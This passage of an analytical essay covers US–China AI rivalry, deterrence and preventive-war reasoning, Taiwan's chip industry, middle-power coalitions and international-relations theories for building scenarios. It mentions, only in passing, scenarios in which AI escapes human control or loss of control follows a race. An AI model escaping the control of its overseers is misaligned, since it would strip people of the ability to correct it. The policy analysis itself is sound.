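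*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published by AI Frontiers, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis had doubted that states would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed by an intelligence recursion because a loss of control would threaten them too. The point about allies is a good one, since a state starting a recursion might face objections from London and Tokyo as well as Beijing. But the reply is more convincing about why states would want to act than about how they would do it, because officials can understand a danger and still do nothing if every option looks worse.

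Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the case for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions, so that readers can judge each claim separately. The steps above can also be judged separately. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a state notices its rival's bid in time, a 60% chance that it is then willing to sabotage it, and a 50% chance that the sabotage works and the rival backs down. The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who finds each step at least as likely as not could still think the whole arrangement would probably fail. But deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government might well abandon a project with a one in five chance of being destroyed, provided it could get most of the benefits of AI more slowly.

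Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take this more favourable view. They consider deterrence promising compared with racing because it could buy time for better safeguards and might cost less than an enormous AGI programme. They would use it especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close, but they accept that it risks military escalation. MAIM is probably more useful as a warning than as a plan. A country rushing towards superintelligence should expect others to interfere, but a government would be unwise to rely on interference to keep the peace.

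### Preparing to survive a rival's breakthrough

*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, the RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller, draws a different lesson from the Cold War, based on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Missile submarines, for example, gave each side weapons that could survive a first strike, which made striking first less attractive. In the Rideout strategy, a resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons would play the same stabilising role. Another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of attack.

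Rideout and MAIM give opposite advice about data centres. MAIM works only if each side's projects stay easy to damage, while Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to be hard to damage. If the United States protected its data centres well enough, China would lose its means of stopping an American bid for dominance. China might therefore act before the protection was complete.

But if Rideout worked for both countries, there would be less to fear, because a state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough doesn't need to prevent it. The strategy therefore looks safest when a state puts defence against new weapons first, shares some of that defence with its rival, and leaves its largest training sites exposed. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also has the practical advantage that nobody has to recognise AGI when it arrives.

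### Why a falling state might attack

Even a war that one side wins is usually worse for both than a deal with the same result, because a deal spares both the losses of fighting. One reason states fight anyway, James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this problem worse, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides could therefore go into a war expecting to win.

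Another of Fearon's reasons, the commitment problem, explains preventive war. Suppose two countries are equally strong today, but one is about to build AGI. The prize they are competing for is worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. If the country that is falling behind fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning everything, which is worth 5 before subtracting losses from the war. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it everything this year, worth 1, but in later years it can expect only about 9p, where p is its reduced chance of winning a later war.

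| Chance of winning a later war | Best peaceful outcome | Value of fighting now | Fights if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5 minus the cost | 3.1 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 5 minus the cost | 1.3 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 5 minus the cost | 0.4 |

If the rising country could promise to split everything equally forever, peace would be worth 5 and fighting would never be worthwhile. But even if it sincerely wants to make that promise, nothing would force it to keep its word once it had AGI, and the other country knows this.

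The losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed everything at stake, so the model gives both countries good reason to avoid one. Sabotage is more tempting because, if it reliably kept the two sides equal, it would also be worth 5, with much smaller losses than war. The table also shows why Rideout might help. If better defences raised the weaker country's later chance from 10% to 40%, that country would attack only if it expected very small losses from attacking.

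History is fairly encouraging about the risk of preventive attack. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its four years as the only nuclear power. The Kennedy administration considered ways of stopping China's first bomb, including joint action with Moscow, but China tested one in 1964 without being attacked. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, provides a framework of the variables that shape the pressure to attack, which is more useful than asking whether AGI "causes" war.

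Whether leaders expect a large shift in the balance of power matters as much as whether one is coming. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many politicians will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about safety but also less likely to start a war over it. This protection against war would weaken if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis rather than accept a threatening change in the balance of power.

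Fearon himself doubts that AGI would change the balance so completely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND collection that also includes Kreps's and Brundage's essays, he argues that a nuclear state could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the falling country keeps its ability to retaliate, and the first row of the table describes a mistaken fear. But a mistaken fear can still start a war, so his argument is reassuring only if both governments believe it. Rendall and colleagues also raise the possibility that AGI could eventually help with the commitment problem by monitoring arms control agreements or making promises binding.

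### Taiwan's chips

People have argued both that Taiwan's chip factories, on which American AI depends, prevent a war and that they make one more likely.

China has reason for restraint because an invasion would probably wreck Taiwan's chip factories or cut them off from the foreign machines, materials and engineers they need. China would lose chips that its own industries use, along with much of its foreign trade. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. The prospect of such losses also gives the United States a strong interest in defending the island.

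Export controls have weakened this restraint for AI. American rules keep the best Taiwanese-made AI chips from Chinese companies, so destroying the factories would hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones. A Chinese leader who thought the United States was about to win the race could see a blockade as a way to slow American AI development. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turns into a war. Selling China more chips would give it more to lose from a war, but would also speed up its AI development. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy because China is building up its own chip industry, which would further reduce its dependence on Taiwan.

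China is still substantially restrained, because phones, cars and machinery need Taiwanese chips too. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so chips would more likely affect the timing of a war than cause one. New factories in Arizona will make the United States less vulnerable, but could also make Taiwan worry that Americans will care less about defending it.

American policy on Taiwan has become less clear. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reported before the September summit that a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, after Trump called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Heritage expected no major policy shift from either side. Still, if Beijing came to believe that Washington would trade Taiwan away, it might take a risk that a clearer American commitment would have prevented.

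### How officials might react

RAND has tested some of these choices in exercises with human players instead of mathematical models. According to Girven, its researchers ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine crisis scenarios about AGI. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which implies about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". The players advise the US president, with a facilitator acting as National Security Advisor. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it calls AGI and asks for government support.

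The players disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured an aggressive response, even one that required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The same intelligence report could therefore lead to deterrence, a faster race or negotiations, depending on which players were present.

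Players also struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to assess them quickly. This is a reason to connect this axis with regulatory capacity, since a government without good AI testers might launch a dangerous operation against a Chinese project that was never going to succeed. Six sessions can't show how often real officials would choose each option, and they show even less about how China would respond, because every player advised the American side.

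The CNAS report divides the future into four phases, and the danger is different in each:

| Phase | Main danger | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | each misjudges how close the other is | talks and an incident channel |
| One is on the cusp of AGI | the other attacks to stop it | limits on the leader that its rival can check |
| Only one has AGI | the leader uses it to coerce, or its rival steals it or attacks in desperation | credible restraint by the leader |
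| Both have AGI | accidents and fast-moving crises | shared rules for military use |

The phases come from CNAS, and the dangers and measures here follow from the arguments above. The second phase looks the most dangerous, because the country that is behind can still act and may think this is its last chance. CNAS warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. That would make a deliberate attack less likely, since there would be no obvious moment for it, but would make a mistaken attack more likely.

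In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes advises policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than try to remove it. That would be awkward, because the United States would open diplomatic channels with China about AGI while also running an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building it. The options to examine include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Such strikes are less far-fetched than they were, because Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. Chinese officials reading the report might find it hard to tell whether the United States was only planning for a strike or intended to carry one out.

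### Signs of change and forecasts

A planner who includes these states in a scenario set also needs to know how the world might move between them.

| From | To | Possible cause | Signs to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | Managed rivalry | an AI accident, or a trade truce that both want to keep | regular talks, a published list of reportable incidents |
| Managed rivalry | Open race | a broken promise or a state AGI project | cancelled meetings, unanswered calls, a sudden merger of AI companies |
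| Managed rivalry | Mutual deterrence | one side seems close to AGI | public red lines, unexplained failures at data centres, new sites underground |
| Mutual deterrence | Treaty | sabotage becomes too costly or risky | foreign inspectors at data centres, shared records of chips |
| Mutual deterrence | Armed conflict | an attack that kills people, or a misread red line | open retaliation, military alerts |
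| Managed rivalry | Armed conflict | a crisis over Taiwan | Chinese inspections of ships bound for Taiwan, evacuations, chip stockpiling |
| Armed conflict | Managed rivalry | a ceasefire | reopened hotlines, talks that include AI |

Several of these signs are ambiguous. A company might put a data centre underground to protect it from terrorists, and data centres can fail without sabotage. Combinations of signs are more informative. If a government announced a red line, moved its own AI work underground and stopped answering the incident channel in the same month, there would be few innocent explanations.

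Forecasts of an agreement depend on how much it has to contain. The AI Futures Project gives odds of 5–20% for a deal as demanding as its Plan A. Another statement of principle is far more likely, because the two presidents produced at least one at each of their 2026 meetings. An agreed definition of an "incident" would be the most telling outcome of Miami or the summits after it, because it would be the first AI commitment between the two governments that either could clearly break.

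The best-known predictions about Taiwan concern 2027. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that China might move against the island within six years. CIA director William Burns said in 2023 that Xi had ordered the army to be ready for an invasion by 2027, but had not necessarily decided to invade. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Burns and the Pentagon were describing what China's forces might be able to do, which is a poor guide to whether Xi will use them. The timing still matters for planning, because China may have a usable invasion force in the same few years in which many AI developers expect to reach AGI.

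## Middle powers and multilateral institutions

Most scenarios about AI and great powers involve two governments, as the Trump–Xi summits did. Scholars disagree about which other states count as middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies and how states describe themselves as common tests. For AI, a more useful test is whether a state controls something the two leading powers need.

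### How other states become bystanders

RAND's models of the AI race have only two players, so they leave out every other state, including middle powers such as the Netherlands. Many arguments against racing leave them out too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that an American race to superintelligence would risk a great-power war, a loss of control and damage to democracy, but it treats the choice to race or hold back as one for the superpowers. Written scenarios often leave the decisions to the superpowers as well. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, Canada hosts Chinese data centres but is only an observer.

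A scenario set commissioned by a government can also leave out that government, as the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios do. Because Britain is a middle power, those scenarios can't include a middle-power coalition that depends on a British decision unless the reader adds it.

### The case for leaving them out

Good evidence supports the simplification. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the American lead in AI supercomputers will last at least another six years. It also notes that the US government could use its control of AI chips to block foreign projects that threatened that lead, so a coalition that wanted to build its own frontier model might need American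 permission to buy the hardware.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes worldwide limits on AI, but its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. Other states with significant power or leverage would be added later. The council would be kept small so that it could act faster.

A scenario with only two powers is probably enough to explore who will build superintelligence first, but not who could slow the leaders down or how AI will affect the several billion people who live elsewhere.

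### What each lever would do

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour et al., 2025), a paper from the AI safety company Conjecture, accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by refusing to supply it. But it expects the superpowers to build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". The paper treats the three countries' refusals as a group, though they would take effect at different speeds.

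| Lever | Holder | What using it would do | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands | limit new chip factories | the machines contain American parts, so American law reaches them |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan | stop most new AI chips within months | new factories in Arizona, and Taiwan's need for American protection |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | South Korea | hold up finished AI processors | an American company, Micron, also makes it |
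| Energy and capital | Gulf states | slow the building of data centres | other sites and investors |
| Access to consumers | European Union | make developers meet EU rules or leave | American retaliation, and companies' option to withhold products |

None of these measures can disable chips that a developer already owns. The Dutch measure is also slow, because withholding a machine affects the chip supply only after the factory that would have used it was due to open. The Netherlands could act faster by withdrawing the engineers who maintain machines already sold.

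China's experience gives some idea of how quickly Dutch leverage over chipmaking could fade. The Netherlands has never let ASML, the manufacturer, sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The United States began pressing for this in 2018, and by the end of 2025 Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype that had yet to make a working chip. "A handful of years" therefore looks like an optimistic estimate of how long China would need to replace the machines. The United States could probably replace them sooner, since American companies already make important parts of them, but it would still need years.

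The Gulf states have used their leverage to bargain rather than to threaten. According to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the United Arab Emirates gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and a large data centre project. It negotiated well, but a state can make this trade only once. After the data centre opens, the host still controls the electricity but depends on the United States for new chips and models.

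The EU's leverage depends on companies choosing to comply with its rules rather than fight them. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that such rules work best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle them quietly. AI is now too prominent for that, and a developer that finds a rule burdensome can ask the US government for help. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* cites 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators as a sign of how organised the opposition to regulation has become.

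### Proposals for a coalition

Amadori and colleagues model an AI race that no international agreement stops. It ends with one superpower dominating everyone else, with AI escaping control, or with a war that the losing side starts while it still can. A middle power might respond with what they call the "Vassal's Wager", allying with one superpower and hoping it wins. For this to succeed, the patron would have to finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%.

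Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI have since proposed a treaty as an alternative. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries outside the treaty, and penalties for dangerous research would rise from sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have around 30% of the output but less than 10% of the people. They therefore could not bring the treaty into force without India or several other large developing countries, which have had little part in designing it.

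Under a plan published by Forethought, a research group, middle powers would instead help the United States beat China and demand access to the best American AI in return. They would build data centres for American companies, buy shares in them and adopt their products widely, so that cutting them off would be expensive. If the United States refused access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Later, they would ask for kill switches on American data centres and for a superintelligence designed never to attack them. Forethought concedes that the last demand might require the United States to hand over military power to AI permanently, which Americans could well consider insane.

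Middle powers would worry less about access if they built a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint would pool the computing power, researchers and data of what it calls "AI bridge powers". *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the case on the OECD's website, says most of the world's top researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But researchers can't train a model without chips, and the EU has 5% of the world's AI computing power.

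Belfield proposes that America's allies use the threat of a joint project of their own as leverage. They would prefer to join an American project and pay their share, but if Washington shut them out, they could put their resources into the joint project instead. This would also slow the American project relative to China's. Belfield notes that East Asian allies have the most leverage, but that their threat is less credible because they rely on the United States for defence against China.

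### What middle powers have done so far

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition" (University of Bath, *The UK and Canada*), and called for middle powers to work together. In April a British minister said Britain would cooperate with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The same month the Canadian AI company Cohere announced a partnership with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which Fortune (2026) presented as part of a search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

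According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), Canada has settled on building its own capacity, passing narrow laws and joining coalitions issue by issue, instead of passing one broad AI law. In October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draft a "Middle Power Charter" at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wanted the charter to cover AI governance.

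Pax Silica, the largest group with actual leverage, is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and the EU had joined in late June despite earlier French opposition. Around the time of the G7 summit in France, BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported that Carney had accepted that the United States could lead a coalition on AI risks. So far, middle powers have mostly used their leverage to get closer to American AI, as Forethought recommends, rather than to restrain it.

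### Leverage, unity and retaliation

Leicht thinks the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty openly sets out what stopping the superpowers would take, and is unworkable for that reason. It gives members no way to back out, and any member that broke it would benefit greatly. If South Korea stopped selling memory to American companies, for instance, Micron could raise its prices and a less scrupulous ally could take over the contracts. Leicht accepts that chipmaking countries have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be "economically suicidal", so they would try it only if the next few years went very badly for them.

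Unity is also difficult because the members' contributions would differ so much. In Leicht's *The Moonshot*, Europe has money and industry but no frontier laboratory, Britain and Canada have researchers, Japan and South Korea have places in the chip supply chain, and Norway and Australia could host data centres. These strengths complement each other, but if any member left, the others couldn't replace its contribution.

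American retaliation is the most serious problem, since Washington could respond to a chip embargo by imposing tariffs, cutting off AI models, or reducing its military protection. The last two would hurt more each year as economies came to depend on American AI. Leicht therefore wants safety advocates to stop trying to govern American developers from abroad and instead help middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse and keep their economies strong.

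These objections are strong against a coalition that tries to force a halt, but much weaker against one that asks for smaller concessions. The United States might well accept foreign inspectors or guaranteed access to models rather than risk losing its chip supply, because neither would make it lose the AI race.

### Planning from Ottawa

Canada is one middle power that has run its own AI scenario exercise. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the exercise's three axes. AI progress could follow five paths, from a stall to superintelligence by 2030. People might or might not control the resulting AI.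 The frontier could have many developers, one developer in each of two countries, or a single leader. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

The organisers preferred extreme and neglected futures. They included controllable superintelligence, which they thought very unlikely, because some companies and governments are counting on it. They listed public administration capacity and geopolitical context among the "other variables" and mostly left them out. The workshop, which Canada's government helped host, therefore had no axis for anything Canada might do.

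The discussion showed how much a bystander country's view of the future depends on its alliances. Participants who considered a future in which only China had superintelligence found no benefits, and some thought it could end the world. They were less worried about an American superintelligence because the United States was an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should "hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This is close to the Vassal's Wager. Ten months later, Carney was describing a rupture. A one-day discussion among 30 people can't establish what Canada's government believed, but scenarios built on the participants' assumption of a friendly United States would soon have been outdated.

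The workshop's recommendations gave Canada a larger role than its scenario axes did. If the AI powers won't cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. The report also separates "no regrets" measures, such as incident reporting, which help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", such as the ability to enforce a ban on superintelligence, which matter mainly in one. It recommends starting both now because there may be no time to prepare the necessary bets after the danger becomes clear.

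### The view from Africa

The African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa has four global scenarios that run to 2050: Sustainable World, Divided World, World@War and Growth World. They cover the state of the world as a whole and what it means for African incomes and poverty, but have no axis for who leads in AI.

In World@War, a series of conflicts makes China dominant sooner. China's economy is 60% larger than America's in 2050, compared with 22% in the programme's business-as-usual forecast. In Africa, income per person and progress against poverty stall or go backwards. The programme acknowledges that this scenario doesn't adequately account for AI that escapes human control, and it is updating the scenario set.

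Kenyan planners would have good reason to keep this structure and add AI to it. For Kenya, it matters less whether an American or a Chinese laboratory is eight months ahead than whether a contest between the two countries disrupts trade, credit and food imports. For the same reason, an incident hotline between Washington and Beijing could do more for Kenya than a seat at an AI summit.

### A ladder of coordination

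Scenario axes that run from conflict to cooperation don't show how much cooperation many states have reached, so a five-level scale is more precise. Governments can often move up several levels without the United States or China, but they can't reach the highest level without them.

| Rung | What governments do | Needs both the US and China? | Nearest existing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | meet and issue statements | no | AI summits, UN dialogue |
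| Shared evidence | agree on what AI can do and what harm it causes | no, but needs access to their models | UN scientific panel |
| Shared standards | test and report in the same way | no, but weak without them | network of AI institutes |
| Binding rules | change their own laws to match | no | Council of Europe convention |
| Verified limits | cap AI development and check each other | yes | none |

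The AI summits, which produce voluntary declarations, are on the lowest rung. They began at Bletchley in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next in 2027. One participant in the Ottawa workshop felt that after Paris the conversation had moved away from safety.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel summarises evidence but can't require companies to provide any, so it depends on what developers and governments publish. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and gave it no power to make rules.

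The network of AI institutes is smaller but does more technical work. It started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, including the United States and Kenya but not China. Its members run joint tests so that results from Singapore and London, for example, are comparable. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name in favour of measurement and evaluation, which describes its work well. Its members share methods, but the network has no standard that developers must meet.

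The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these that creates legal duties. It binds countries that ratify it and takes effect once five have done so, including at least three Council members. It requires them to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. Each country chooses how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the convention to national security. The convention's legal duties put it on a higher rung than the network, but because of these limits it probably has less effect on frontier developers.

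As of late 2026, nobody has reached the highest level of governance. CFG's treaty test requires binding limits, so a world with all four of these bodies working well would still fail it. African Futures and Innovation doubts that the existing patchwork can become a mandatory global system without American and Chinese support. In a report on the deadlock, Chatham House (2026) similarly describes coordination as "close to impossible" under the current politics of AI, and advises states to plan what they would do after an AI crisis. Middle powers could write the standards and train the inspectors in advance, so that the United States and China would have a system ready to join.

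Scenario writers could record how binding an agreement is separately from whether the United States and China have joined it. Otherwise, a binding treaty among 60 other countries might get the same middling score for cooperation as a vague statement signed by both powers.

### A two-power scenario with a coalition added

One version of the Ottawa workshop's "Hypercompetition" scenario has two superintelligences in 2030, one under the American government and one under the Chinese. Projects in Europe and the Middle East are behind. Neither power can defeat the other without great losses, and a miscalculation could start a catastrophic war.

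Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan form a coalition that stops selling chips and chipmaking equipment to both powers. Suppose also that the United States would otherwise reach superintelligence in January 2030, that progress runs at half speed without new chips, and that the United States completes its own supply chain in January 2031. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the timing matters.

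| Coalition acts in | United States reaches superintelligence in | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| never | January 2030 | none |
| January 2027 | January 2032 | 24 months |
| January 2029 | January 2031 | 12 months |

An early embargo gains twice as much time, but voters in 2027 would have seen less reason for it. It could also give China the lead, even if it treated both countries equally. If China starts eight months behind and loses only six months because it already makes many of its own chips, it would reach superintelligence in March 2031, ten months before the United States. Washington would foresee this, so it would be most likely to retaliate when the embargo would work best.

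Now suppose the coalition keeps selling to both governments, but only if its inspectors can count the chips in each government's data centres and its members can buy access to the resulting models.

| In the original scenario | With chips in exchange for inspection and access | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| both reach superintelligence in 2030 | much the same date | no |
| each may misjudge how close the other is | neutral inspectors report computing power, but not what the models can do | partly |
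| other states have little to bargain with | they have access to models while the chips still matter | yes, for a few years |
| each government's executive controls its AI | the same | no |
| people can control superintelligence | the same, because the scenario assumes it | no |

The coalition makes a mistaken war somewhat less likely and leaves its members better off, but it doesn't stop the competition or establish whether superintelligence is safe. If AI could escape control in this scenario, the extra time from an embargo would be much more valuable, and the risk of putting China ahead might be worth taking.

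Adding the coalition also creates a danger not in the original. Each power would have a reason to break it up by threatening or bribing one member. Taiwan, already a possible cause of war, would be the most exposed. The other members would have to decide beforehand how to respond if a member were threatened or bribed.

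## What theories of international relations assume about the axes

A planner who expects Washington to punish a chip coalition, or expects the coalition to hold together, relies on a theory of how states behave. The choice of axes also relies on a theory, because using a variable as an axis assumes that it changes the outcome. Scholars of international relations have argued about such assumptions for decades, and those from each main school would build a different set of scenarios.

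### Power and overtaking

Structural realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can protect them from each other. Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a state therefore can't be sure its friends won't become enemies, and that even widespread changes inside states don't alter this. In his view, even nuclear weapons changed only how some states protect themselves, and a realist would probably expect the same of AI.

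Realists would treat rivalry between the two strongest AI powers as close to a constant. Their axes would be the number of great powers and how capability is divided among them, and they would drop regime type and most of domestic governance. Waltz's 1979 book counts political stability and competence among the ingredients of power, so a realist might keep regulatory capacity if it helped a country build AI. But better regulators would not make the country less threatening. Middle powers would also matter less, because alliances matter less when there are only two great powers.

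Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state and overtakes it. In 1980 Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest powers had fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and in only about half of those cases. A planner who accepted this theory would treat rivalry and the power gap between the United States and China as a single axis, and ask how fast the gap was closing.

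Realists who follow Waltz tend to regard two evenly matched powers as fairly stable, while Organski's followers see the approach to parity as the most dangerous time, for reasons similar to those in the preventive war model. A scenario set that treats a narrow American lead as dangerous in itself is closer to Organski's view. It may also stretch the theory, because Organski and Kugler measured power by national output, and a country whose AI models are eight months behind is not necessarily about to overtake.

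### Agreements and shared beliefs

Robert Keohane, who developed institutionalism in the 1980s, accepted that states are self-interested and that nobody can force them to keep their promises. He argued that they can still cooperate where they share interests, because standing arrangements help them learn what others are doing and make later agreements easier to negotiate. An institutionalist would keep coordination separate from rivalry and add an axis for the difficulty of monitoring. Being able to count each other's chips easily might let two hostile countries make a deal that two friendlier countries without inspectors could not.

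Keohane also thought such arrangements were easier to maintain than to create. If he was right, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 may be worth more than its limited contents suggest, provided both governments use it.

Realists and institutionalists both take states' interests as given. Wendt (1992) argues in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* that states learn whom to fear from how they treat each other. The United States, for example, saw British missiles differently from Soviet ones, although both could destroy American cities. Wendt describes three kinds of security system. In a competitive system, each state counts the other's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic one, each looks after its own security and is indifferent to the other's. In a cooperative one, each treats the other's security as partly its own responsibility.

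A constructivist would give the rivalry axis these three values instead of a scale from low to high. Race rhetoric would be one cause of rivalry, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave warned. But Wendt accepts that states currently live in a competitive world and that shared beliefs, once established, confront individuals as facts, so constructivism doesn't imply that two presidents could end a race with a friendly speech. Planners should probably assume that rivalry changes slowly.

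### Regime type and ratification

Many liberal scholars tie conflict to regime type. In the 1980s, Michael Doyle drew attention to how rarely liberal democracies fight each other, although they fight at least their share of wars against other states. Another scholar, whom Waltz quotes, called the rarity of wars between democracies "the closest thing we have to an empirical law" in the field.

Waltz thinks other causes may explain the peace between democracies. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and he attributes their restraint to fear of Germany. People also change their minds about which countries count as democracies. Some American scholars had admired Germany's honest elections and free press, but after August 1914 Americans decided that Germany had been the wrong kind of democracy.

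The democratic peace, if it is real, holds only between democracies, and the United States and China are very unlikely to both be democracies by 2030, whatever happens to American democracy. American democratic decline would matter more for relations with Canada, Europe and Japan, where the democratic peace now applies. A planner who accepts liberal theory should therefore connect regime type to the behaviour of middle powers as well as to the US–China rivalry.

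Domestic politics can also block an agreement without any change of regime. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and each also has to satisfy groups at home who can approve or wreck the result. Putnam calls the set of agreements those groups would accept a "win-set", and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

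Suppose limits on AI training are rated from 0 (no limit) to 100 (a complete halt). Chinese officials and generals would accept nothing looser than 40, because a loose limit would leave China behind. The US Senate would accept nothing stricter than 50, so any limit from 40 to 50 could pass. If an election lowers the American maximum to 35, no deal is possible, even though neither country fears the other more than before. If the maximum falls only to 42, a deal is still possible, and the American negotiator gets better terms by truthfully saying that the Senate won't accept a stricter limit.

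Ratification need not involve a vote. Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so a planner should account for domestic bargaining in Beijing too. Putnam distinguishes deliberately breaking a promise from involuntary defection, in which a leader can't get the promise approved at home. Foreign pressure can also help a domestic faction. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the American, German and Japanese governments each agreed to economic policies that a minority of their own officials already wanted. A Chinese demand for inspections might likewise help American officials who want to inspect their own developers. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives on the Vietnam War talks to challenge Putnam's theory.

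None of these scholars was designing AI scenarios, so the choices below are inferences from their arguments.

| School | Keep | Merge or drop | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | division of AI capability | drop regime type and aim, hold rivalry constant | number of great powers |
| Power transition | American lead over China | merge rivalry with the lead | speed of catching up, China's dissatisfaction |
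| Institutionalism | coordination, rivalry | drop regime type | cost of monitoring |
| Constructivism | rivalry, with three values | merge coordination with it, since working together changes how states see each other | shared beliefs |
| Democratic peace | regime type | merge rivalry with it | which pairs of states are democracies |
| Two-level games | coordination, domestic politics | merge persistence with coordination | what each side could ratify |

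### The security dilemma

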